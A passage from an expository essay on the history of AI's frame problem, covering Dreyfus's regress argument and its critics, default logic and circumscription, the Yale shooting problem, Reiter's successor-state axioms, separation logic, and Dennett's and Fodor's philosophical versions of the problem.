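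Dreyfus put the question most directly to Terry Winograd, who was developing a computer language for descriptions much like Minsky's. He argued that, to be consistent, Winograd would have to describe every type of situation in the same way as every type of object, and the program would have to recognize each situation from within another. "But where would such a regress stop?" he asked. Winograd himself had written that the choice of which frames to try was a "very open area", and Minsky had already admitted the same about retrieval in his memo.

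The best-known wording of the objection comes from *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), which says that any AI program using frames would be caught in "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". A Physics World column, *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019), attributes these words to the 1972 book, although that book appeared before Minsky proposed frames. The column also dates the RAND paper to 1964, whereas a reply that Seymour Papert wrote at MIT in January 1968 dates it to December 1965.

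Dreyfus's account of Minsky also needs correcting. The 2007 paper describes Minsky as convinced that "a few million facts" would solve the problem of common-sense knowledge. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, puts the number at a few hundred thousand, and the 1992 introduction puts it at 10 million. All three figures fall within the range Minsky gave in 1968. He thought a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He added that readers who disagreed could multiply by ten.

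But Minsky had added the condition that the million facts be "properly organized", and he warned in the same discussion that it is hard to classify knowledge in a way that works for many kinds of problem. By 1974 he called the selection of what is relevant "a key issue". So he and Dreyfus agreed that storing facts was the easier part, but disagreed about whether better-organized descriptions could enable a machine to select the relevant ones.

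Dreyfus's most concrete case against them uses another of Eugene Charniak's stories about Jack's birthday. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". A reader knows that "it" is the new kite. Papert and his colleague Ira Goldstein suggested that the birthday frame should supply the missing default that someone who has an object doesn't want another one. They added that a storyteller will mention any exception. Dreyfus pointed out that the default is false for dollar bills, cookies and marbles, and that nobody telling a story about marbles would bother to mention this. The rule holds only if everything else is equal, and he thought that nobody could explain what that means without starting another regress.

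The example shows that the text doesn't contain all the exceptions. It is weaker as a proof that the task is impossible, since a program could learn about marbles separately and would still do well if it sometimes misjudged an unusual present.

### What experts do

Dreyfus also offered an account of how people cope. The RAND paper listed forms of information processing that he considered uniquely human, including *fringe consciousness*, a background awareness of things one isn't attending to. He illustrated it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which short angled strokes at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even though the viewer is attending to the lines and not the strokes. Similarly, a bettor might be dimly aware of a great deal about horses and people without going through it item by item.

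His other main notion was *zeroing in*. A chess master sees that some part of the board looks promising or dangerous and works out moves there, rather than starting with every legal move. In 1977 the program CHESS 4.5 won a tournament in Minnesota against strong players by examining about three million positions to choose a move. Masters generally consider fewer than 100 possible moves, and they still played far better. By 1979 Dreyfus thought his original explanation inadequate because it left out the thousands of games that a master has played or studied. He now suggested that the current position reminds the master of earlier ones, which direct attention to what is critical, such as White being overextended. A program can't determine this from the board alone, because the same advanced pieces can be overextended under one long-term strategy and well placed under another.

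Stuart Dreyfus, a specialist in operations research, turned the idea into a theory of how people acquire a skill. It has five stages, which the brothers illustrated with chess:

- A *novice* applies rules to features that anyone can identify without understanding the game, such as the total value of each side's pieces.
- An *advanced beginner* also notices things that depend on the position as a whole, such as a weakness on the king's side.
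- A *competent* player chooses a goal and considers what is relevant to it.
- A *proficient* player sees without deliberating what the position is about, for instance that White must attack the king's side, but may still have to work out how.
- An *expert* sees what to do, and the right move simply comes to mind.

On this account, rules belong mostly to the early stages. Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs using rules he had drawn from specialists, held that a person who learned to tie shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that everyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides with invisible ones.

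The Dreyfus brothers saw common sense as the same kind of skill. They suggested that children who play with liquids and solids for years learn how to respond to a vast number of typical cases without ever acquiring a theory of liquids. Adults have the same kind of expertise with rooms. Where Minsky's program would use its room frame, a person entering a familiar kind of room ignores the dust unless they are a janitor, and the windows unless it is hot.

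Much of the support for this account comes from how expertise feels, and critics objected that the feeling reveals little about the mechanism. Papert, for example, noted that his view of a clear blue sky contained no sign of the separate receptors in his retina. The 1992 introduction has a better argument, which doesn't depend on introspection. The more people know about a subject, the more easily they recall what is relevant to it, while the programs of the time became slower as they acquired more facts. This suggests that people don't store and search their knowledge as those programs did, though it doesn't show how they do it.

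Dreyfus also predicted in 1979 that wherever expertise rests on experience, some experts would continue to outperform the best programs. This prediction failed for chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won by examining enormous numbers of positions, so the match is little evidence for or against Dreyfus's description of human players. It does show that a machine can sometimes succeed without their skill.

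### Papert's reply

Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968), predates the book and answers the RAND paper and a 1967 article. Much of it is angry, and Papert clearly enjoys describing how he arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program at MIT, which beat him soundly. But it also contains two arguments that anyone who accepts the regress has to address.

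Dreyfus had complained, in his racehorse example, that a machine that left out some factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human being. Papert answered that so would any other human being. He called the mistake the "superhuman human fallacy", because it compares the machine with a person who never overlooks anything. The reply succeeds without disputing any of the four premises, by rejecting Dreyfus's assumption that an intelligent program must be sure of finding every relevant fact. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus accordingly admits that human bettors aren't omniscient either, and claims only that they can recognize the relevance of an allergy if they come across it. This standard is fairer and harder to dismiss. An assistant that never sees the finance director's message has made an ordinary mistake, but one that reads the message and moves the meeting anyway has failed in the way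 that concerned Dreyfus.

Papert's other argument is about the circle between parts and whole. The RAND paper had claimed that since each word contributes to the context that gives the other words their meaning, a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert offered a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Here too *x* depends on *y* and *y* on *x*, but anyone who knows some algebra can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1 without knowing either first. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that divides a line drawing of a scene into separate objects. Where one edge runs into another to form a T, the junction doesn't show which of the surrounding regions belong to an object and which to the background. Guzman's program combines many such ambiguous clues into an interpretation of the whole scene. A program could treat the drawing of a face in the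 same way, guessing that the curved line is a mouth and keeping the guess if the other lines make sense as a nose and eyes.

Papert thus accepts that features and context depend on each other, as premise 4 implies, but denies that the program must settle the context first. He is right, and his point is enough to show that the circle is not a logical impossibility, but it doesn't show how a program could handle the racehorse. Someone who writes two equations has already decided that there are two unknowns, and Guzman's program only had to consider lines, regions and the places where they meet. Nobody has listed the unknowns for a horse race, and goldenrod would probably not be on the list. Papert conceded that computations with many interdependent variables were poorly understood. Researchers didn't even know the shortest time in which an ordinary computer could find the closest match to a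 given item in a long list.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, later wrote in a history of the field that the replies to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged" his central objection, which was about analyzing context into separate elements. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote this judgment with approval, but it seems too harsh on Papert, whose equations address part of the objection.

### Simon and the chess masters

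Herbert Simon had claimed since the 1950s that computers could have intuition. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that he and his collaborator Newell announced then that intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusive to human beings. Simon later explained that intuition is simply recognition, of the kind that lets people put a name to a friend's face. Something in the situation acts as a cue, he said, which gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

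His main evidence came from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. So the advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns, each of which can bring to mind a suitable move.

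If he is right, premise 4 is false for experts. A stored pattern picks out the features that matter, so the player doesn't need to consult a wider context first. Dreyfus accepted much of this, since his own masters also rely on resemblances to earlier games. But he denied that a program could capture the resemblance by comparing features. He argued that moving one pawn to the next square can change a position completely, while two positions can be alike even if no piece is on the same square in both. This rules out counting matching squares but not better measures, and Chase and Simon's groups already depended on relations between pieces, such as one defending another.

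Simon's reply therefore works for chess, but chess is an easy case because everything that can affect the choice of a move is on the board or in the rules. A player never has to consider whether the weight of the pieces matters. The facts that could matter to someone betting on a horse race have no such limit. A bettor who has never heard of an allergic horse can still see, on learning of the allergy, that it is a reason to bet on another one. Recognizing a stored pattern doesn't obviously explain how the bettor sees this.

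Skill doesn't obviously explain the bettor's ability either. Taylor attributed it to a "general grasp" of what it is to strain to win, which lets a person imagine countless ways the effort could go wrong. This describes what the bettor can do but doesn't show how. Minsky had complained in 1968 that using words like "insight" and "gestalt" confuses naming the problem with solving it, and his complaint applies to "general grasp" too.

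### How a regress can end

A more general reply is that a regress of rules can end in a process that doesn't consult a rule. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold without first establishing that temperature is relevant. A computer carries out an instruction because of the way its circuits work. If it had to look up another instruction to carry out each one, it would never do anything.

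The University of Houston handout draws the same conclusion from an example about plants. If we recognize a plant by a rule about its leaves and bark, we also need rules for recognizing leaves and bark, and so on, until we reach something we recognize without a rule. But if we can recognize the smallest elements without a rule, we may be able to recognize the plant that way too. The reply denies premise 3, at least if that premise means that a machine must select and list the features of a context before it can recognize the context. Some process might respond to the whole situation at once.

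Dreyfus could hardly object, because he explained people's escape from the regress in the same way. When we justify what we do, he wrote, we sooner or later have to fall back on "this is what we do". He also never held that the regress applied to every possible machine. In 1972 he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an intelligent artificial agent from components sufficiently like a human being's. Twenty years later he welcomed neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to examples instead of following rules that relate one feature to another. He doubted, though, whether their early successes would generalize. Researchers were simulating these networks on digital computers, which he had declared in the 1960s to be incapable of intelligent behaviour.

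This reply defeats the regress as a general argument about machines. The objection remains strong against the design Dreyfus mainly had in mind, where every judgement of relevance comes from an explicit description or rule. But making a process stop at the right context is much harder than making it stop, which is easy. An assistant that immediately recognizes the request to move the budget meeting as routine escapes the regress but will still overlook the finance director's message.

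## From 1980: logics that assume things stay the same

Logicians mostly left Dreyfus's regress alone and worked on Minsky's narrower complaint that ordinary logic is monotonic, so that a new fact can never remove a conclusion. McCarthy agreed that this was a real limitation. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he granted that some human reasoning isn't deduction and described one kind, which he called "a way of jumping to conclusions". He still saw no reason to give up logic, because he thought logicians could define the jump precisely and use it alongside deduction.

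Reasoning is non-monotonic if learning something new can remove a conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who typically meets an adviser on Thursday afternoons. The student concludes that they will meet next Thursday, although nothing proves that next Thursday is typical. When the student hears that the adviser will be out of town all week, the student withdraws that conclusion but keeps the rule that they meet on typical Thursdays.

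The law of inertia is the presumption that things stay as they were unless something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that monotonic logic can't express this rule because the rule has an open-ended set of exceptions. A programmer should be able to apply the rule to an object's colour today and add an exception for a pot of paint tomorrow.

Raymond Reiter's default logic and McCarthy's circumscription, two ways of writing such rules, appeared in 1980 in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

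### Reiter's defaults

Default logic adds a new kind of rule to ordinary logic. Each rule, called a default, has a premise, a conclusion, and a condition that has to be consistent with everything else the program concludes. A small example comes from Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and then Bob enters. An axiom states that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards. It follows that Bob is now in the room, but not that Alice still is. With In₀ for "in the room before" and In₁ for "in the room after", the missing rule is

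In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)

where M means "it is consistent to assume". In words, if *x* was in the room before, and nothing rules out that *x* is still there, conclude that *x* is still there. So Alice is still in the room. A matching default for people outside keeps Carol outside. It doesn't apply to Bob, because the axiom about entering already puts him in the room. If the program then learns that Alice climbed out of the window as Bob came in, the first default no longer applies to her and the conclusion goes.

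Reiter's own version, the frame default, covers any property and any action. This single pattern could replace all 49,700 frame axioms in the earlier example.

The definition looks circular, since what the program may conclude depends on what is consistent with its conclusions. Reiter dealt with this by guessing a set of conclusions, then working out what follows when the program uses only the defaults whose conditions are consistent with that set. If the result is exactly the guessed set, it is an *extension*, a set of beliefs that a reasoner could hold together.

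Some sets of defaults have more than one extension. In a famous example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A reasoner who accepts only what holds in every extension draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist, which seems right.

Gryz gives another example. Hermann is one of the Pennsylvania Dutch, who speak German and are usually born in Pennsylvania, but German speakers in general are usually born outside the United States. Most people would conclude that Hermann was born in the United States, because his background already explains his German. Default logic again produces two extensions, with no means of choosing between them, and here that seems wrong. Gryz concludes that choosing would require identifying which information is relevant in the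 context, and that this is hard to write down in logic.

### McCarthy's circumscription

Circumscription assumes that there are as few exceptions as the facts allow. Minsky supplied the test case. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he again argued that logic, even non-monotonic logic, was unsuitable for common sense. His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone might think of. McCarthy replied in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) with the rule

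bird(x) ∧ ¬prevented(x) → can-fly(x)

On its own, the rule is close to a tautology because it doesn't specify what prevents a bird from flying. McCarthy added facts about what does: being an ostrich, being a penguin and being dead. Circumscribing "prevented" means assuming that it is true only of the things the facts require it to be true of. The program can then infer that nothing prevents flight except these three conditions. If Tweety is a canary, and similar steps show that none of them applies to Tweety, then Tweety can fly. Anyone who thinks of another obstacle can add it to the list without changing the rule.

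This is a good answer to Minsky's point about exceptions, but someone still has to specify what the program should minimize and what it may reinterpret in the process. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) shows how this can go wrong. It uses a single term, "abnormal", for exceptions of every kind. Birds are abnormal because most objects can't fly, and penguins are abnormal because most birds can. If the program is also free to decide what counts as a bird, a penguin, an ostrich or a canary, it can eliminate every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy suggested keeping instructions about such choices in a separate "policy" database, though he found this idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

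He also observed that a default can be a convention about what people have to mention, rather than a claim about probability. If a builder delivers a birdcage without a top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody said that the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so. A default can also express a policy, such as holding a meeting on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise.

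### Load, wait, shoot

To express the law of inertia, McCarthy applied "abnormal" to combinations of a fact, an event and a situation. With T(f, s) for "fact *f* is true in situation *s*", the law becomes

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

In words, a fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscribing AB should then keep changes to a minimum. McCarthy hoped this would give the right results for blocks that a robot can move and paint. According to Lifschitz, it didn't, and Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale proved the failure with a much simpler example, now known as the Yale shooting problem.

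Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person whom later writers call Fred. Hanks and McDermott used four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
4. The law of inertia holds, in the form just given.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting. The gun should therefore stay loaded, and Fred should die. But the axioms also allow a second story, with just as little change:

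| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred stops being alive at the shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Every model must contain an abnormality. The gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded afterwards, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal for Fred. If it isn't, axiom 4 implies that something abnormal happened to the gun during the wait. Circumscription rejects a model only if another model has some but not all of its abnormalities, and no others. Here each model has exactly one abnormality, and the two are different, so both models are minimal. The program may conclude only what is true in both, so it can infer that Fred is alive after the wait,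 but not whether he is alive at the end of the story.

People reject the second model because they think forwards in time. They assume that the gun stays loaded during the wait, and then accept that Fred dies. One reaches the second model by starting at the end, assuming that Fred stays alive through the shot because facts normally persist through events, and inferring that the gun can't have been loaded. Circumscription gives no reason to prefer either order. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which gives the right answer here. But Hanks and McDermott noted that this preference isn't right in general. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded.

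Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they restated the problem in default logic and in a third non-monotonic logic, which McDermott had helped invent. They concluded that these logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning, and that claiming circumscription solved the frame problem had been wishful thinking. Vladimir Lifschitz had already designed a new form of circumscription that could give priority to earlier events. Hanks and McDermott replied that in this case the preference for earlier events was the real theory, and that the logical axioms were just "hopefully harmless decorations" on it.

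They were right that minimizing change isn't enough. But their wider verdict on default logic went too far, because they had tested a translation of McCarthy's abnormality axioms and not Reiter's frame default. The unintended model depends on using axiom 3 backwards, to infer from Fred's survival that the gun is unloaded. Suppose axiom 3 is instead a one-way rule that only lets the program infer Fred's death from a loaded gun. With the frame default, the gun then stays loaded, since nothing implies otherwise, and Fred dies. Lifschitz describes how logicians later adopted one-way rules of this kind for the effects of actions.

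### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a different solution that uses ordinary monotonic logic, in a paper that describes it in the title as "a simple solution (sometimes)". Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert had already shown how to replace frame axioms with statements about what could explain a change. Reiter turned this idea into a systematic procedure, which Soutchanski (2025) sets out in *Introduction to Situation Calculus* with some of Reiter's teaching slides.

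Take the colour of an object. Let do(a, s) be the situation that results from action *a* in situation *s*. The derivation has four steps:

1. Collect every action that affects colour. In this case there is only painting, so if *a* is the action of painting *x* the colour *c*, then *x* has colour *c* in do(a, s).
2. Assume that the list is complete. If *x* had colour *c* before the action and doesn't have it afterwards, someone must have painted *x* a different colour.
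3. Turn this around. If *x* had colour *c*, and the action wasn't painting it a different colour, then *x* still has colour *c*.
4. Combine the first and third steps into one statement.

The third step yields a frame axiom, but one that covers every action at once. It implies that an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, opens a door or elects a prime minister. The combined statement is a successor-state axiom. For any property F, it has the form

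F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

where γ⁺ gives the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ those under which it makes F false. In words, a property holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it already held and the action did not make it false.

For painting and moving, the two axioms are

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′(a = paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c))

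Position(x, p, do(a, s)) ↔ a = move(x, p) ∨ (Position(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃p′(a = move(x, p′) ∧ p′ ≠ p))

Suppose again that someone paints the red object A blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The first half of the colour axiom implies that A is blue after the painting. Moving is not painting, so the second half applies to the move and A stays blue. The position axiom implies that A is now in the garden.

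With 100 actions and 500 properties, the program needs 500 successor-state axioms, one for each property. These replace both the 49,700 frame axioms and the 300 rules about what changes. Most are short, because the 300 changes are spread across 500 axioms. Another 100 axioms state when each action is possible, for a total of 600. The program must also distinguish the actions from one another, such as painting from moving. Stating that each pair differs would take another 4,950 axioms, but the program can compare the names instead. A programmer who adds a new property now writes one axiom instead of going through all 100 actions.

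The same method gives the right answer in the Yale example. Waiting isn't among the causes that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded when someone shoots.

Reiter's axioms also make it easier to answer questions about a long series of actions. Soutchanski describes a technique called regression, which replaces a question about the latest situation with an equivalent question about the one before, and repeats this until only the initial situation is left. For example, a university's records program can check whether Bill can register for a course, drop it, and drop it again. A student can drop a course only while enrolled in it, so the second drop requires Bill to be enrolled after the first, but under the enrolment axiom he isn't. The program doesn't need to make separate inferences about other students and courses.

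The method depends on step 2, which assumes that the axioms include every cause that can change the property. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption. It involves jumping to a conclusion, as circumscription does, but the programmer does it in advance, outside the logic. If the programmer later remembers that moving an object into the pot of paint also changes its colour, they have to revise the old axiom, which states that only painting changes colour. Adding a new axiom without revising the old one would create a contradiction.

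### The "sometimes" in Reiter's title

Reiter's method works for simple actions that happen one at a time and have definite results. It doesn't directly cover tossing a coin, or picking up a block without specifying which. In its basic form, it also can't represent how long an action takes or continuous movement. Simultaneous actions add further difficulties because each may change the effects of the other. In 1977 McCarthy considered concurrent events the most difficult unsolved problem in representing knowledge for AI.

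A programmer who uses successor-state axioms has to write indirect effects into them explicitly. For the spoon in the cup, this means working out that moving a cup also moves whatever is in it, and including this among the causes that change a spoon's position. This is manageable for cups and spoons but laborious for a machine with many connected parts.

The frame default turned out to be better suited to such machines. In 1987 its prospects looked poor, because nobody had applied it to a specific problem and there seemed to be no software for reasoning with it. That year, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already contained something very similar. In Prolog, a rule can depend on the program's *failure* to prove a statement, much as a default depends on the absence of contrary information. Prolog had therefore been a partial implementation of default logic since before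 Reiter published it. Faster programs called answer set solvers followed, and in their notation the default that keeps Alice in the room takes one line:

in1(X) :- in0(X), not -in1(X).

By 2001 a program called the RCS Advisor was using a version of this rule for the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, which manoeuvred the shuttle in space. The program checked whether a manoeuvre was still possible when several components had failed. It represented an action such as flipping a switch only by its direct effect, the switch's change of position. General rules about the system determined the indirect effects, and the frame default kept everything else as it was. Lifschitz concludes that by then the frame default had been "fully exonerated".

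Murray Shanahan, who wrote a 1997 book called *Solving the Frame Problem*, considers the logical problem "more-or-less solved". Gryz quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 judgement that every solution had failed in at least one respect. The disagreement is partly about standards. No single method handles concurrent, uncertain and continuous actions together with indirect effects as simply as Reiter's axioms handle painting and moving. But Shanahan's verdict is fair for the logical frame problem, because there are now several good answers to the question McCarthy and Hayes asked in 1969.

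### The frame rule in program verification

Programmers who want to prove their software correct face a version of the same problem. A command may change one location in a computer's memory, and the proof must show that millions of others are unchanged. Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and Hongseok Yang set out a solution in 2001, as part of a system called separation logic.

A statement {P} C {Q} in this logic means that if P describes the memory before command C, then C runs without a memory error and Q describes the memory if it finishes. The new ingredient is the symbol ∗. P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, one described by P and the other by R. The frame rule is then:

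from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

provided that C doesn't assign a new value to any variable that R mentions. Suppose that locations *x* and *y* both contain 3, and a command stores 4 at *x*. To verify the command, one needs only a proof about *x*: the location contains 3 before and 4 after. The frame rule then adds that *y* still contains 3, without a separate proof.

Replacing ∗ with an ordinary "and" would make the rule unsound, because *x* and *y* could then name the same location, and storing 4 at *x* would change *y* too. The symbol ∗ excludes this possibility. The rule also relies on the meaning of {P} C {Q}, which requires P to account for all the existing memory that the command uses, since otherwise the command might cause an error. The command therefore cannot access the memory that R describes.

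The frame rule lets a verifier check each part of a large program separately, looking only at the memory that part uses. Infer, a tool that Facebook developed to find errors in its own code, grew out of this work. The rule works partly because computer memory consists of separate locations, and a command affects a location only by writing to it. Moving a meeting, by contrast, can upset the finance director's plans without changing the director's message.

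### Choosing what to describe

All these methods start from a list of actions and properties that someone has chosen. Given suitable axioms for a calendar, an assistant could infer that moving the budget meeting to Thursday changes the room booking but not the guest list. It could also infer that the finance director won't get the figures in time, if a programmer had included "the finance director gets the figures in time" as a property and specified that a meeting after Wednesday makes it false. But someone writing general axioms for calendars has no reason to include that property.

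Choosing the causes is just as hard. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) suggests that the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which properties may ultimately limit the approach. The law of inertia depends on choosing sensible properties, a weakness that the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked.

Circumscription has a similar limit. McCarthy described its conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. He added that a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on these conjectures. In *A Bird Can Fly*, he considered adding a predicate, relevant(x, P), meaning that object *x* is relevant to problem P, so that a program could reason about Tweety without assuming that no other birds existed. He wrote that he hadn't yet worked out how to do this.

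## The 1980s to 2008: Dennett, Fodor and robots without world models

While logicians looked for ways to state that most things stay the same, philosophers took up the question McCarthy had left open of how a program could tell what is relevant, and they called this the frame problem too. Daniel Dennett brought the phrase into philosophy in 1978. A few years later, in *Cognitive Wheels*, he apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term. He used it for what Hayes called "the whole pudding", roughly the problem of how anyone or anything with a lot of knowledge can use the right part of it in time to act. He thought AI had discovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed.

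### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduced the problem with a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has a record of this, but it never infers that the bomb will come out along with the battery. R1 has the same weakness as STRIPS, in which an action changes only what its lists mention.

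The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1D1 would have reached the conclusion about the bomb with enough time, but it had no reason to consider the bomb before the walls.

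The last robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and then the bomb goes off. Even if all its labels are correct, R2D1 has to derive and examine each implication before labelling it, so ignoring one takes as much work as thinking about it. Dennett concluded that a robot must work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, and that it can't choose this part by going through everything it knows.

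Dennett argued that the robots' problem was not a lack of knowledge about what usually happens. He imagined giving R1D1 perfect statistics, so that it knows the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last figure matters, but the robot can't tell this from the probabilities. The philosopher James Fetzer held that the frame problem is just a case of the problem of induction, since both concern which inferences about the future are justified. But in Dennett's example, the robot could justify all its predictions and still be blown up.

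Dennett compared such a robot to a walking encyclopedia, which will walk over a cliff despite all it knows about cliffs and gravity. McCarthy objected, in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), that an encyclopedia wouldn't even walk, and that it would need a mechanism to use the facts, like the reasoning program he and Hayes had wanted. This is a fair correction, but McCarthy admitted that nobody had built such a mechanism and that the difficulties were poorly understood.

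Dennett pointed out that someone making a midnight snack doesn't stop to consider whether the mayonnaise has turned to concrete, but would be surprised to find that it had. He suggested that a robot should at least be capable of such surprise, because it shows that the robot expected something else. He also suggested that people avoid disasters less by foresight than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their own progress often. This seems to me the most practical idea in the paper, though checking doesn't help when a step can't be undone, and a person still has to remember the right mistake at the right time.

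### Fodor's arguments

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher then at MIT, was more pessimistic. He made three arguments that writers often conflate, although an answer to one may not answer the others.

The first is about where relevant information can come from. Fodor, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), contrasted thinking with reflexes and perception. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows that they are equal. Fodor called such processes *encapsulated*, meaning that they can use only a limited part of what a person knows. This makes them fast and easier to study.

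By contrast, a chess player's thinking about a move can depend on the position, on beliefs about the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win or is just fooling around. Fodor compared this to scientific discovery, where evidence from one field can unexpectedly bear on another. If any belief can be relevant to any other, nobody can specify in advance which part of memory a program should search. Fodor therefore dismissed frames and similar structures as "jumped-up habits". He thought they missed what was most puzzling about thought, including its use of analogy.

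Fodor's second argument is about when to stop thinking. Suppose a robot has taken a cup out of a cupboard and updated its records of the cup and the spoon inside it. It can safely assume that everything else is unchanged only if it has found all the changes. Checking whether it has found them all requires more thinking, which again raises the question of when to stop. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot with 50 facts could check them all and stop, so the problem is serious only for a machine that has many facts and no way to limit its search.

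The third argument is stranger. Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he turns it off, they all stop being fridgeons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is easy to express in logic. In the form of Reiter's successor-state axioms, it takes one line:

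Fridgeon(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (Particle(x) ∧ a = switch-on) ∨ (Fridgeon(x, s) ∧ a ≠ switch-off)

Fodor objected to the usual reason for using the law of inertia, which is that most actions leave most things unchanged. But if being a fridgeon counts as a property, turning on a fridge changes an astronomical number of things. The law is therefore reasonable only for a suitable choice of properties, and Fodor asked what makes a choice suitable.

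The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about induction. He defined "grue" so that before a certain date only green things are grue, and after it only blue things are. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

A programmer can deal with fridgeons by leaving them out. The argument is still useful because it is less obvious whether some other properties can be left out, such as whether the finance director gets the figures in time.

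### Sleeping dogs and search engines

Several AI researchers replied that the philosophers were discussing a different problem. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In a 1985 note, McCarthy proposed that "frame problem" should keep its narrow meaning and that the wider question should have another name. He liked Drew McDermott's suggestion, the "prediction problem". According to the note, both men considered the narrow problem essentially solved by non-monotonic reasoning. A year later, McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem, a simple example in which the main non-monotonic logics failed to yield the expected conclusion.

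Hayes and McCarthy were right about the history of the term. But as Lormand (1998) points out in *Frame Problem*, explaining human thought as computation still requires answering the philosophers' questions.

McDermott offered an answer to part of them in a 1987 paper subtitled "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He observed that most programs don't go through all their facts after an action. Like STRIPS, they change only the records that the action affects, on the principle of letting sleeping dogs lie.

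This is a good answer to the worry about computation, but it doesn't help a program decide which three records to change. When R1 pulled out the wagon, it too assumed that everything else stayed the same. McDermott could reply, as Papert had in 1968, that people also miss consequences. A beginner at chess may not notice that a move loses, despite having all the information needed to see it.

Another reply is that Fodor underestimated how quickly a machine can search a large store. A search engine can pick out the pages that contain both "banana" and "mandolin" from billions in a fraction of a second, so a process doesn't need a small, sealed-off memory to be fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that somebody has already chosen the words, which leaves unexplained how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task.

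For the budget meeting, an assistant could search years of email for "budget" almost instantly, but it would miss a message from the finance director that asks only for "the figures by Wednesday". Searching for "Wednesday" would find the message, probably along with hundreds of others, but the assistant would need a reason to try that word and would then have to see why that one message mattered.

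### Drawing a limit

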